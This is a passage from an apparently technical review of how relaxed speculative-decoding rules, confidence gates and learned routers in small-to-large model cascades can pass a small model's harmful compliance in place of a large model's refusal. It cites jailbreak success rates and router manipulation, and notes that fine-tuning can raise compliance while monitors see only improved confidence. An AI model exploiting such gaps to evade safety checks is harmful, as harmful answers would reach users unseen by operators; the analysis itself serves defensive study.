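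By the standard definition, the two distributions in the running example are 0.296 bits apart. If the three thresholds are in bits, this is below all of them, so the system would not defer and would comply 70 percent of the time. With greedy drafts, which Holsman and colleagues used in their main experiments, it would always comply. Retraining the small model to comply 99 percent of the time, a more severe change, would trigger deferral because the distributions would then be 0.72 bits apart.

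Holsman and colleagues bound the divergence over a whole reply by the product of the number of tokens, the share that come from the small model, and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and 85 percent of tokens from the small model, the bound exceeds 1 after four tokens and no longer limits the divergence. They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee the large model's quality. An earlier system, the Big Little Decoder, also defers when a divergence passes a threshold. Narasimhan and colleagues note that its original version can finish some replies without any check by the large model.

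When the exact test would reject a drafted token, *ARC-Decode* computes a Local Tolerance Score, which estimates how much accepting the token would change what the large model writes next. It accepts low-risk tokens and applies the standard check to the rest. In principle this should help preserve refusals, since an opening such as "Sure" changes the continuation far more than a synonym does. But according to *SENSE* (2026), *ARC-Decode*'s guarantee covers only the shift in the next step's distribution, and a small shift at one step can still lead to a different reply.

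The table applies the formulas to three versions of the example. Each entry is the probability that the system opens with "comply" when it samples its drafts.

| Rule and setting | Running example (p = 0.10, q = 0.70) | Retrained small model (p = 0.10, q = 0.99) | Undecided large model (p = 0.40, q = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Lenient ratio test, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
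| Diff, α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| OPT, α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Token-specific cascade, α = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Equal mixture of p and q | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Divergence threshold, 0.3 bits | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The settings are not equally strict, because α means something different in each rule. The last column varies least. When the large model spreads its probability over several tokens, the small model determines the next token under most of these rules.

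### What happens to task quality

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their cascades on translation and summarisation, pairing a T5 model of 77 million parameters with one of 800 million or 3 billion. On English-to-German translation with the 800-million model, the token-specific cascade matched the large model's quality at 1.85 times its speed, OPT at 1.95 times and the lenient ratio test at 1.61 times. When each method could take as long as the large model alone, the token-specific rule reached a BLEU score (overlap with reference translations) of 22.5, compared with 18.3 for OPT and 17.3 for the lenient test.

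They also paired Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. On every benchmark except TriviaQA, the token-specific cascade matched the large model with fewer rejections than the other methods, and it often scored higher than the large model alone. It can do so because the rule is designed to favour correct text and can keep the small model's answer where the small model is better. But a system that scores higher than the large model is not sampling from p, so the higher scores are also evidence that the output has drifted from the large model's.

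*Revisiting Lossy Verification* suggests that some of these gains come from cutting off improbable tokens, which can itself improve answers. A fair comparison therefore applies the same cut to the large model and then verifies exactly. Against this baseline, the token-specific cascade scored 0.38 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points lower on the much harder AIME competition problems. The explanation is consistent with Narasimhan and colleagues' finding that the rule's advantage over OPT shrinks at lower temperatures, where improbable tokens are already rarer.

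Some errors in the cascade's output reflect the small model's habits. In one test of tool use, the small model wrote a function as "x^2" and the large model wrote "x**2", the Python form that the grader required. The cascade's output had the small model's notation in 14 runs, and the reverse error never occurred. Both forms were presumably probable enough under p to pass verification, so q determined which one appeared. Similarly, a refusal and a partial answer to a borderline request could both be probable enough to pass, and q would then determine which one appeared.

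*Revisiting Lossy Verification* then examined what protects quality in collaborative rules, using Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Interpolation lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 76.5 percent with exact verification to 71.5 percent at its gentlest setting and 46.0 percent at its loosest. With the lenient ratio test, accuracy stayed between 74.5 and 78.0 percent.

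An ablation on the programming benchmark MBPP+ showed why. The lenient test differs from interpolation in two ways: it adjusts the blend for tokens the small model proposes too rarely, and it caps the probability of tokens the small model proposes far too often at p/ℓ. The system solved 50 to 66 percent of the problems with only the adjusted blend, and 75 to 76 percent with only the cap, which is about the same as exact verification. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* calls the excess above the cap "overshoot" and concludes that suppressing it matters more than how a rule mixes the two models.

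The overshoot principle matters for refusals because a small model with weak safety training overshoots on the tokens that begin a compliant answer. In the example, the ceiling held "comply" to 0.20. The ceiling also limits the gain in speed. In the ablation, the system with only the ceiling accepted about 5.5 tokens per pass, compared with 5.4 under exact verification. On MATH, the Qwen pair generated between 4.5 and 4.7 tokens per second under every method. A pair of Llama models gained more from the lenient test, going from 67 to 89 tokens per second at one setting with no loss of accuracy.

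Judges did well only on tasks similar to their training data. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* trained one mainly on school mathematics, and at its strictest setting the system scored 85.8 percent on MATH, nine points above exact verification. At the loosest setting, accuracy on the tool-use benchmark fell from 88.2 to 47.0 percent. Refusals are less like school mathematics than any of these benchmarks are, so the MATH result is no reason to expect such a judge to preserve refusals.

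The damage can be greater when a drafting system proposes several alternatives at once. EAGLE-3 uses a small network attached to the large model to draft a tree of candidate tokens. A truncation-based check goes through the candidates in order, and under the cascade rule it always accepts the first one in the acceptable set. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* proves that the resulting mismatch persists even as the draft distribution approaches p. At α = 0.5, if the large model gave "comply" a probability of 0.40 and "comply" were the first candidate, the system would comply every time.

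With Llama 3.1 8B and EAGLE-3, typical acceptance averaged 69.8 percent on MATH, compared with 76.1 percent for exact verification with the matching truncation. On a multilingual test, the figures were 27.9 and 36.7 percent. The results for Qwen3-8B are less clear. Typical acceptance averaged about 61 percent on MBPP+, compared with 55 percent for the matching baseline, but its score jumped from 49 to 70 percent between neighbouring settings. The theory does not predict such a jump, so noise or a grading fault is a plausible cause.

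All four main benchmarks in that study have automatically checkable answers, and it left out open-ended dialogue, where most refusals occur. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, covered more ground but also measured quality and speed only. They compared five relaxed rules with exact verification across twelve model pairs and six datasets, at T = 1. At the loosest settings, the average changes in accuracy on the graded tasks were:

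| Rule | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Token-specific cascade | 0.5 |
| Mentored decoding, a lenient ratio test with a divergence limit | 3 |
| OPT cascade | 14 |
| CACTUS, which boosts the drafted token within a divergence limit | 19 |
| A variant of Fuzzy Speculative Decoding | 21 |

The gap between the two cascades is expected from their formulas, since OPT compares how peaked the distributions are, while the token-specific rule evaluates the drafted token using p. Wang and colleagues point out that, of the five rules, only the token-specific rule can reject a token that exact verification would accept.

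With the rules that accept the most tokens, those accepted only because of the relaxation tended to have low probability under the large model. The first word of a harmful answer is such a token when the large model would normally refuse. The extra acceptances also often failed to save time, because the replies got longer. Averaged over all 360 combinations of model pair, dataset and rule, the relaxed systems accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass as exact verification but wrote replies 1.54 times as long. A few extreme cases raise the average length, and the median reply was only 1.08 times as long. Still, 114 of the 360 combinations needed more passes of the large model than exact verification did.

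## Gates that read the small model's own confidence

Relaxed verification still runs the large model on every draft. An ordinary cascade saves more by calling the large model only when the small model's output looks doubtful, and the usual measure of doubt is the probability that the small model itself assigned to that output. For a single token, the gate keeps the small model's choice if

max q(v) ≥ t

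where t is a threshold set by the operator. Otherwise it defers. This is Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. It needs no training and no access to the large model, and Gupta and colleagues call it "remarkably hard to surpass" in most classification tasks.

The savings from Chow's rule are less certain for text. In one of Narasimhan and colleagues' summarisation tests, a token-by-token cascade using the rule had to run slower than the large model alone, at 0.93 times its speed, to match its quality. They also ran the rule inside speculative verification, where it still does not use p.

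### Scoring a whole answer

A complete reply y₁…yₙ has n token probabilities, and the gate has to reduce them to one number. The most direct extension of Chow's rule adds up their logarithms, which gives the log-probability of the whole reply:

s = Σ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The averaged version divides s by n. The quantile version sorts the token probabilities and takes the one at a chosen level. Level 0 gives the probability of the least probable token, and level 0.8 gives the value that 80 percent of the token probabilities fall below.

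The sum is biased against long replies, because every extra token adds another negative term. When Gupta and colleagues tested a French-to-English cascade of two FLAN-T5 models, the sum sent too many long translations to the large model. The average over-corrected for length and sent too many short ones. The lowest token probability detected repetitions and unknown characters well, while level 0.8 tended to defer short outputs.

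No version was best on every task. Gupta and colleagues compared each version with random deferral, using the area under the curve of quality against deferral rate. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, level 0.8 was 7.3 percent better than random and the sum was 2.6 percent worse. On Swahili questions, level 0.8 was 9.7 percent worse than random and the sum was 9.7 percent better.

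None of these tests involved refusals, but the choice of formula affects them too. Suppose a small model can refuse in 10 tokens, each with probability 0.90, or comply with a harmful request in 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The full refusal has probability 0.35 and the full harmful answer about 0.00004, so a gate that sums the token log-probabilities defers the harmful answer to the large model first. An operator who switches to the average, to avoid wasting money on long replies, loses this accidental protection because the harmful answer now scores higher (0.95 per token against 0.90) and the gate defers the refusal first.

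Averaging also hides a low probability on the first token, which does much to determine whether the model refuses. If the other 199 tokens of the harmful answer each have a probability of 0.95, reducing the first token's probability from 0.70 to 0.10 lowers the geometric mean only from 0.949 to 0.939.

### The optimal rule

Chow's rule approximates a better one that no ordinary cascade can compute. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the rule that minimises errors plus the cost of calling the large model. In Narasimhan and colleagues' version for tokens, the gate should defer if

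E[ℓ(v, q)] > E[ℓ(v, p)] + c

Here v is the correct next token, ℓ is the loss a model incurs on it, E is the average over correct text, and c is the cost of a call. If the loss is 1 when a model's top choice is wrong and 0 when it is right, the gate should defer when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than c.

Chow's rule drops the large model's term, effectively treating its expected loss as constant, and estimates the small model's loss as 1 − max q. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the small model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

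In the running example, suppose the correct opening is "refuse" with probability 0.95. The small model's top choice is "comply", so its expected loss is 0.95, while the large model's is 0.05. The optimal rule therefore defers whenever the penalty for deferring is below 0.90. Chow's rule instead estimates the small model's loss from its confidence in "comply", which gives 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, it keeps any draft with an estimated loss of up to 0.40, so it keeps this one.

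Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a gate using only the small model's confidence works as well as any gate could if confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the large model's advantage. This holds, for example, when the large model is equally reliable on every input. The gate does worse when the large model is a specialist, when some labels are random, or when the inputs differ from the training data. They demonstrated the specialist case with image classifiers, training the second model on every dog picture but as few as 2 percent of the others. A gate that used only the first model's confidence wasted calls by sending the second model pictures of other things. When the gate also used the second model's confidence, it learned to send mostly dog pictures.

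A large model with much better safety training is, in this sense, a specialist in harmful requests. It can outperform the small model by far more on these requests than on ordinary questions, even though the small model may be no less confident on them.

### Why q alone cannot reveal disagreement

If a gate's score depends only on q, changing p changes neither the score nor the decision. But when the gate keeps the draft, drift equals TV(q, p), which does depend on p. For example, suppose q is 0.30 for "refuse" and 0.70 for "comply", which gives a score of 0.70. Drift is 0 if the large model has the same distribution, 0.60 if it refuses with probability 0.90, and 0.70 if it always refuses.

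This follows from the definitions. It also applies to entropy, quantiles, the confidence the small model states in words, and the agreement among several of its samples, since a gate can compute all of them without the large model.

The table varies the small model instead, with p fixed at 0.90 for "refuse" and the threshold at 0.6.

| Small model's q("comply") | Score | Decision | TV(q, p) | System complies |
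|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | keep | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | keep | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | defer | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | keep | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | keep | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The gate defers to the large model only when the small model is undecided. Suppose fine-tuning (further training on new examples) raises q("comply") from 0.70 to 0.95. The small model's distance from the large model then grows from 0.60 to 0.85, but the change would look like progress on a dashboard because confidence goes up and calls to the large model go down.

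Raising the threshold to 0.8 helps only with the original small model. That model's confidence score is 0.70, so the gate defers to the large model, and the system complies 10 percent of the time. After the fine-tuning, the score exceeds 0.8, and compliance rises to 95 percent with no change to the gate.

A well-behaved model can also produce a score of 0.95. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests. That token usually begins a sentence such as "I cannot assist with that request." A gate that reads only the highest probability cannot distinguish this refusal from the fine-tuned model's compliance.

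The argument does not establish how often such failures happen. If small models tended to be unsure wherever they differed from large ones, a confidence gate would work well in practice even though it cannot detect those differences directly. Its safety therefore depends on an empirical correlation between the small model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the large model.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong answers

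Most of the evidence on that correlation comes from questions with known answers. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested four small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with 1 billion each, and SmolLM2 with 360 million. Mudgal paired these with larger models to make seven cascades. Each cascade answered questions from BoolQ (yes or no), HellaSwag (sentence completion), the easy and hard ARC science sets, and WinoGrande (which noun a pronoun refers to).

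In 32 of the 35 combinations of cascade and dataset, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, and right and wrong answers had the same near-zero values, so a threshold on entropy could not separate them. Mudgal attributes this to small models skipping the reasoning and giving a short answer such as "A" or "Yes", with a probability above 0.999 for each token.

These numbers may be unreliable. Three cascades share the same Qwen model and two share SmolLM2, so the 35 combinations contain only 20 distinct pairs of small model and dataset, with 20 to 50 questions each. Some accuracies are also implausible. Qwen scored 5 to 8 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50 percent, so the grading program may have failed to read many answers. The entropy figures also conflict with Mudgal's other main result. On one HellaSwag question, Qwen answered "D" with zero entropy,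 yet five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If every token had a probability above 0.999, a five-token answer would be the same more than 99 percent of the time. Part of the collapse may therefore come from how the software computed entropy.

Mudgal's alternative is semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question disagree in meaning. Deferring to the larger Phi-3.5-mini when semantic entropy was high raised SmolLM2's accuracy on both ARC sets from 15 to 65 percent. The method used about 640 tokens per query, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. It didn't help with Gemma 3, which consistently gave the same wrong answers.

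In the running example, this method would help much more against the original small model than against the fine-tuned one. Suppose the gate samples five openings and defers unless all five agree. With q("comply") at 0.70, all five comply 17 percent of the time, and the system complies about 25 percent of the time. With q("comply") at 0.95, all five comply 77 percent of the time, and the system complies about 80 percent of the time. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) checks for agreement among several different small models, which could expose a change in one of them but not a weakness they share.

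Newer small models can do better. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, asked three of them to judge whether pupils' explanations met a marking criterion and to state the probability that the judgment was correct. Stated confidence is useful because some commercial providers do not reveal token probabilities. Burleigh compared 2,100 decisions with the majority view of three expert markers. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

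| Small model | AUROC | Distinct confidence values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 |

The cascade from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the markers almost as closely as Opus alone did (a kappa of 0.802 against 0.819) and cost 76 percent less. The Gemini cascade could not match its large model at any threshold, because the small model reported nearly the same confidence every time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where almost all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were near 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

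All three models were less confident where the markers had disagreed, so their confidence tracked how hard a decision was. That is different from tracking whether a small model and a large one will disagree about a harmful request, because the request may be easy to answer.

A scorer trained to predict whether answers are correct can work better than raw probabilities. *HARISSA* (2026) refers a local model's doubtful answers to a person. With 10 percent of queries referred, 4.9 percent of the questions in a reasoning set still had wrong answers when a trained probe selected the referrals, compared with 7.6 percent when selection was based on the reply's probability.

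### Confidence that an answer should be given

A perfectly calibrated gate can still pass a harmful answer. If a small model gives accurate instructions for making a poison and assigns them 95 percent confidence, that confidence is justified, and a gate that tests correctness works as intended when it keeps the reply. The large model might be able to give the same instructions but refuse.

Benchmarks can record a refusal as uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* scores any reply without a readable answer as 25 percent confidence, the level of a guess among four options. Most such replies were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

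*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested how well models predict their own refusals, which is closer to what a safety gate needs. The models predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated their confidence and the request's harmfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.216 for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. But even if a small model correctly predicts its own compliance, that provides no information about whether the large model would refuse, though the small model's harm rating might.

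The best evidence in favour of confidence gates comes from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*. They ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four safety-trained models and measured the average entropy per token of the replies. Harmful replies had higher entropy in every model:

| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
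| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

A gate that defers on high entropy would thus catch some harmful replies without any safety training of its own, but the entropy distributions of harmful and safe replies overlap. Shen and colleagues' statistics imply that the best single threshold for each model would defer harmful replies at a rate 57 percentage points higher than safe ones for Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 points higher for Llama 3.2 3B. An operator would also choose the threshold to suit ordinary traffic, but these figures do not compare harmful replies with ordinary answers.

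Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which repeats refusals until they become highly predictable but leaves jailbroken replies unfamiliar to the model. If so, the signal depends on the small model's safety training being intact. Fine-tuning the model on harmful answers would make them familiar, so their entropy should fall. Shen and colleagues also used the link in reverse. They rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for low-entropy replies, without any safety labels, which raised the share of jailbreaks it resisted from 84.3 to 99.1 percent. Nobody in these studies measured the entropy of a small model that had lost its safety training.

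### Tuning the small model's confidence

One response is to train the small model to be unsure when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, propose a training loss for this called Gatekeeper:

L = α · L_corr + (1 − α) · L_incorr

L_corr rewards confidence in tokens the model already predicts correctly. L_incorr pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability wherever its top choice is wrong. A low α gives more weight to L_incorr, which improves deferral but makes the small model less accurate overall.

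Rabanser and colleagues tested a cascade of 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models on the ARC science questions, the MMLU knowledge test and school mathematics. They report deferral seven times as good as the untuned model's on ARC's easy set and ten times as good on the hard set. They also ran image tasks, but neither their training nor their tests covered refusals. They assume that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, which is false when the small model refuses a harmful request and the large one complies.

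Gatekeeper could in principle make the gate's decision depend on p. Rabanser and colleagues allow the large model's outputs to be used as the correct labels, so an operator could include harmful prompts in the training data and treat the large model's refusals as correct. In the running example, training would lower the small model's probability of "comply" from 0.70 towards 0.50. The score would drop below 0.6, the gate would defer, and compliance would return to 10 percent.

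This protection would have two weaknesses. For language models, Gatekeeper's gate averages entropy over the whole reply, so an even split between two openings raises the average for a 200-token answer by only 0.005 bits per token. Later fine-tuning could also remove the learned uncertainty, because it is stored in the small model's weights.

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found that tuned confidence can fail when the inputs change. They trained a Gatekeeper cascade on clean images and then degraded the test images. With mild noise, the large model was still right 84 percent of the time and the small one 67 percent, but confidence no longer identified the images worth deferring. When the images degraded gradually over 30 frames, the gate deferred less often as the small model got worse. The deferral rate fell from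 50.5 percent to between 34 and 39 percent, and accuracy fell from 92 percent to between 80 and 85. The experiment used small image classifiers, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is in text.

A related method trains models to say "I don't know". In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a chain of five models, ordered from most to least cautious, answered 90 percent of the MATH problems correctly with an average of 1.58 queries. The models learned to abstain when their answers were likely to be wrong, so this training would not make them withhold an answer that is harmful but correct.

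### Learned rules and proxies

Another option is to leave both models unchanged and train the gate. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on a set of labelled examples, record where the large one was right and the small one wrong, and train a small network to predict those cases from q. This gives the gate some indirect information about p, because it learns how the large model usually compares with the small one for a given pattern in q. In their image tests, this helped in all three situations where plain confidence does badly. The gate can overfit, however, and one version did so with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units.

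Gupta and colleagues' learned gate for text takes the quantiles of the token probabilities as input. On the general-knowledge set TriviaQA, it was 15.5 percent better than random deferral, compared with 4.8 percent for the best of the three fixed quantiles they report. But quantiles don't record which token each probability belongs to. If a refusal and a harmful answer have the same list of probabilities, the gate receives the same input for both, so no amount of safety data could teach it to separate them.

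Features that carry meaning would remove that limit. Gupta and colleagues also tried adding the small model's internal representation of its answer, and then one from an early layer of the large model, which raised the TriviaQA figure to 19.6 percent. The last version gets new information from the large model but requires running part of it. They trained and tested all these gates on answer quality alone. A gate trained on one version of the small model would also be out of date once someone fine-tuned that model.

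*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) estimates the large model's confidence without running it. A proxy network of 86 million parameters takes only the question as input and predicts how likely the large model is to be right. A classifier combines this prediction with readings from the small model's internal layers. Warren and Dras tested the cascade with Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

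The new system's largest saving was on BoolQ, where it cut the total cost by 42.5 percent. It deferred 15 percent of questions to match the accuracy of a plain confidence gate that deferred 40 percent. The proxy did not produce this saving, since a version without it did slightly better on BoolQ. The proxy helped more on MMLU, even though its predictions were generally poorly calibrated. Warren and Dras did not train or test it on safety either.

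Fine-tuning the small model would not change the proxy's output, because the proxy reads only the prompt. But the proxy predicts only the large model's confidence, so in the running example a perfect proxy returns 0.90 without indicating that the confident choice is "refuse". A gate that only compares the two confidences therefore has the same weakness as the Diff rule, which is that it keeps the small model's draft when that model is confidently wrong.

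A proxy that predicted the large model's probability of refusing would avoid this problem. It would return about 0.90 for the example prompt whatever happened to the small model, and the gate could defer whenever the prediction was high. This proxy is in effect a separate prompt classifier, and its reliability would depend on the attacks in its training data. In *False Floors* (2026), one model flagged at least 99 percent of attacks written in three templates but only 6.7 percent of those written in another.

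## Separate gates that assign whole queries to a model

Many commercial systems use a separate model to assign each query, rather than relying on the small model's confidence. In Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a language model chooses between small, fast models and GPT-5 according to the query's complexity, the cost and the speed required. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites a reported saving of up to 60 percent from this arrangement.

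### Routers and decision models

A router chooses a model using only the prompt, whereas a cascade's decision model uses both the prompt and the small model's answer. According to Sun and colleagues, most cascades with a decision model have two or three stages and follow FrugalGPT, an early system in which a small language model estimates how reliable each answer is.

If someone removed the small model's safety training, a router would still send it the same prompts. A decision model could detect the change only if it had been trained to identify which answers to pass on.

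Suppose that, in the running example, a decision model keeps anything that looks like a complete answer and treats a refusal as a failure to answer. The system keeps the small model's answer the 70 percent of the time that it complies. The other 30 percent of the time, the small model refuses and the large model takes over, complying one time in ten. The system therefore complies 73 percent of the time, more often than either model alone. If the decision model instead kept refusals and deferred everything else, the system would comply 7 percent of the time.

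### What the gates learn to predict

Most gates learn to predict how good an answer will be and rarely account for harm. The survey in *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes the usual router as a lightweight model that estimates the quality of each candidate's response. It may be trained to predict difficulty, preference or correctness, and a harmful request can look easy by all three measures.

A router that predicts difficulty checks for signs that a query needs a stronger model, such as mathematics or long chains of reasoning. A threatening letter is no harder to write than a letter of complaint, so a request for a threatening letter would seem suitable for the small model.

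Preference routers learn from people's choices between two answers. The best-known are the four in RouteLLM, an open-source project that used about 80,000 comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website and 120,000 synthetic ones. Each estimates the probability that the large model's answer would win, and sends the query there if

P(large model wins | x) ≥ α

where x is the prompt and α is a threshold set by the operator. If the large model refuses a harmful request and the small model answers it, a voter who wanted the answer will probably choose the small model. A router trained on such votes would learn that the large model is a poor choice for harmful requests.

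*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the four routers calculate this probability. The first is a fine-tuned BERT classifier that predicts a win, a tie or a loss. The second uses matrix factorisation to give each model a quality score for the query, then compares the two scores. The third, a similarity router, looks up past comparisons on similar queries. The fourth, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, predicts the small model's score from 1 to 5 and adds up the probabilities of scores below 4.

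They also report the median probability for several sets of prompts:

| Router | School mathematics | General knowledge | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.552 | 0.587 | 0.419 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.262 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Similarity | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0.221 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.336 | 0.203 | 0.162 |

All four routers gave harmful prompts the lowest median of these three sets, although the similarity router barely distinguished between them. An operator who set α so that half the knowledge questions went to the large model would therefore send at least half the harmful prompts to the small one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set, so this imbalance does not appear in their tests, but a real router has to use one threshold for mixed traffic.

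Decision models are usually trained to predict whether an answer is correct, so, like the confidence gate, they can accept answers that are accurate but harmful. If the small model refuses a query, they may well send it to the large model, because a refusal doesn't answer the question.

### The error decomposition

Sun and colleagues derive a formula for how much worse a cascade performs than its large model alone. For each model i in the cascade, let

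- kᵢ be the share of inputs for which the system returns model i's answer
- eᵢ be model i's error rate on those inputs
- Eᵢ be the error rate the large model would have had on the same inputs.

Every input ends with exactly one model, so the shares add up to 1. The cascade's error rate is Σ kᵢeᵢ, and the large model's error rate on the same traffic is Σ kᵢEᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

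excess error = Σ kᵢ(eᵢ − Eᵢ)

For inputs that reach the large model, eᵢ and Eᵢ are equal, so that term is zero and the sum covers only the smaller models. Each smaller model contributes the share of inputs it keeps, multiplied by how much worse it does on them than the large model would.

The derivation only requires sorting inputs by which model answered them, so it holds for ordinary traffic with no attacker. It also works for any yes-or-no property of an answer. Below, "error" means complying with a harmful request.

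If the gate keeps 800 of 1,000 harmful requests for the small model, and the small model complies with 70 percent of them, it gives 560 harmful answers. The large model would have complied with 10 percent of those requests, or 80. If the large model complies with 40 of the other 200, the system gives 600 harmful answers in total, compared with 120 from the large model alone. The difference is 480 answers, or 48 percentage points, which equals 0.80 × (0.70 − 0.10). The 40 harmful answers from the large model don't affect the difference because they are in both totals.

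The table repeats the calculation for other cases, including the two decision models described earlier.

| Case | Kept by the small model | Small model complies | Large model would comply | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak small model | 80% | 70% | 10% | +48 |
| The same model after harmful fine-tuning | 80% | 95% | 10% | +68 |
| Router keeps only requests that both models usually refuse | 80% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
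| Small model safer than the large one | 80% | 5% | 10% | −4 |
| Decision model keeps compliance | 70% | 100% | 10% | +63 |
| Decision model keeps refusals | 30% | 0% | 10% | −3 |

In the fourth row the sign reverses because the small model complies less often, so the system is safer than the large model alone. The last row is also negative, even though its small model is less safe than the large one. The sign depends on how the small model's answers compare with the large model's on the inputs the small model keeps, and its behaviour on those inputs can be very different from its average.

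Sun and colleagues prove that the excess is positive if the large model is at least as accurate as each smaller model on the inputs that the smaller model keeps, and strictly more accurate on at least one of these groups. They call the condition mild, since later models in a cascade are usually stronger. But a model can be stronger on average and not on every group, and a good gate selects inputs where the small model does well. If the gate kept only correct answers, eᵢ would be zero and the cascade could not do worse than the large model. Some of Narasimhan and colleagues' speculative cascades did outscore their large models.

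The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a three-model cascade, suppose the smallest model keeps half of all requests with a gap of 30 points, and the middle model keeps 30 percent of all requests with a gap of −10 points. The condition fails for the middle model, but the excess is still positive, at 15 − 3 = 12 points.

Excess error grows when the small model keeps more inputs or when its gap on them widens. Both Sun and colleagues and Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that users can manipulate such gates. Excess error can also grow without manipulation, for example when new kinds of request look easy to the router or a developer updates the small model. After the fine-tuning in the table's second row, a router still sends exactly 20 percent of requests to the large model, so an operator who monitored only the routing share would not notice the change.

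### Where routers sent harmful requests

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) measured both parts of the formula, although with models that are now old. The paper tested three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. One Bedrock router routed queries between Llama 3 8B and 70B, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmful requests were 50 prompts from AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that went to the large model.

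| Router | Simple arithmetic | Easy programming problems | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 99.8 | 4 |
| BERT | 98 | 100 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 70 | 24 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 64 | 7 | 10 |

The open-source routers sent nearly all the arithmetic to the large model, though the small model could answer it just as well. Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers react more to a query's category than to its difficulty. If so, two of the three treat harmful requests as a category for the small model. The third did no better than random assignment, which would send about half of the harmful requests to each model.

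For the safety test, Kassem and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Mistral-7B. The attack success rate for Mistral was 100 percent, whether the request was in plain words, strengthened by an automated attack or reworded to be persuasive. For GPT-4o it was 0 percent on the first two types and 60 percent on the persuasive versions. By the formula, the matrix-factorisation router's excess on plain requests is 0.96 × (1.00 − 0), or 96 points. On the persuasive versions it can't exceed 40 points, because GPT-4o's own rate was already 60 percent.

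Much of that result comes from the choice of Mistral-7B, which refused nothing in the test. The small Llama in Kadadekar's experiment refused 93 percent of AdvBench prompts, so with a model like that in Mistral's place, the same router would add about 7 points on plain requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a harder mixture of 50 plain harmful prompts and 200 jailbreaks, with Mixtral 8x7B as the small model. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time against Mixtral and 10.4 percent against GPT-4o, so a router that sent a representative half of these prompts to Mixtral would raise the attack success rate about 33 points above that of GPT-4o alone. Kassem and colleagues did not measure attack success for the models behind the Bedrock routers, so we can't tell from those routing shares alone how many harmful answers the systems would give.

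It is unclear why the open-source routers behave this way. Kassem and colleagues looked up the training examples closest to the 48 AdvBench prompts that went to Mistral, and report that 45 of the prompts closely resembled training data. They suggest that the router learned the pattern from that data. But they also state in their discussion that the training data related to AdvBench mostly favours the large model, which would instead lead the router to send these prompts to the large model.

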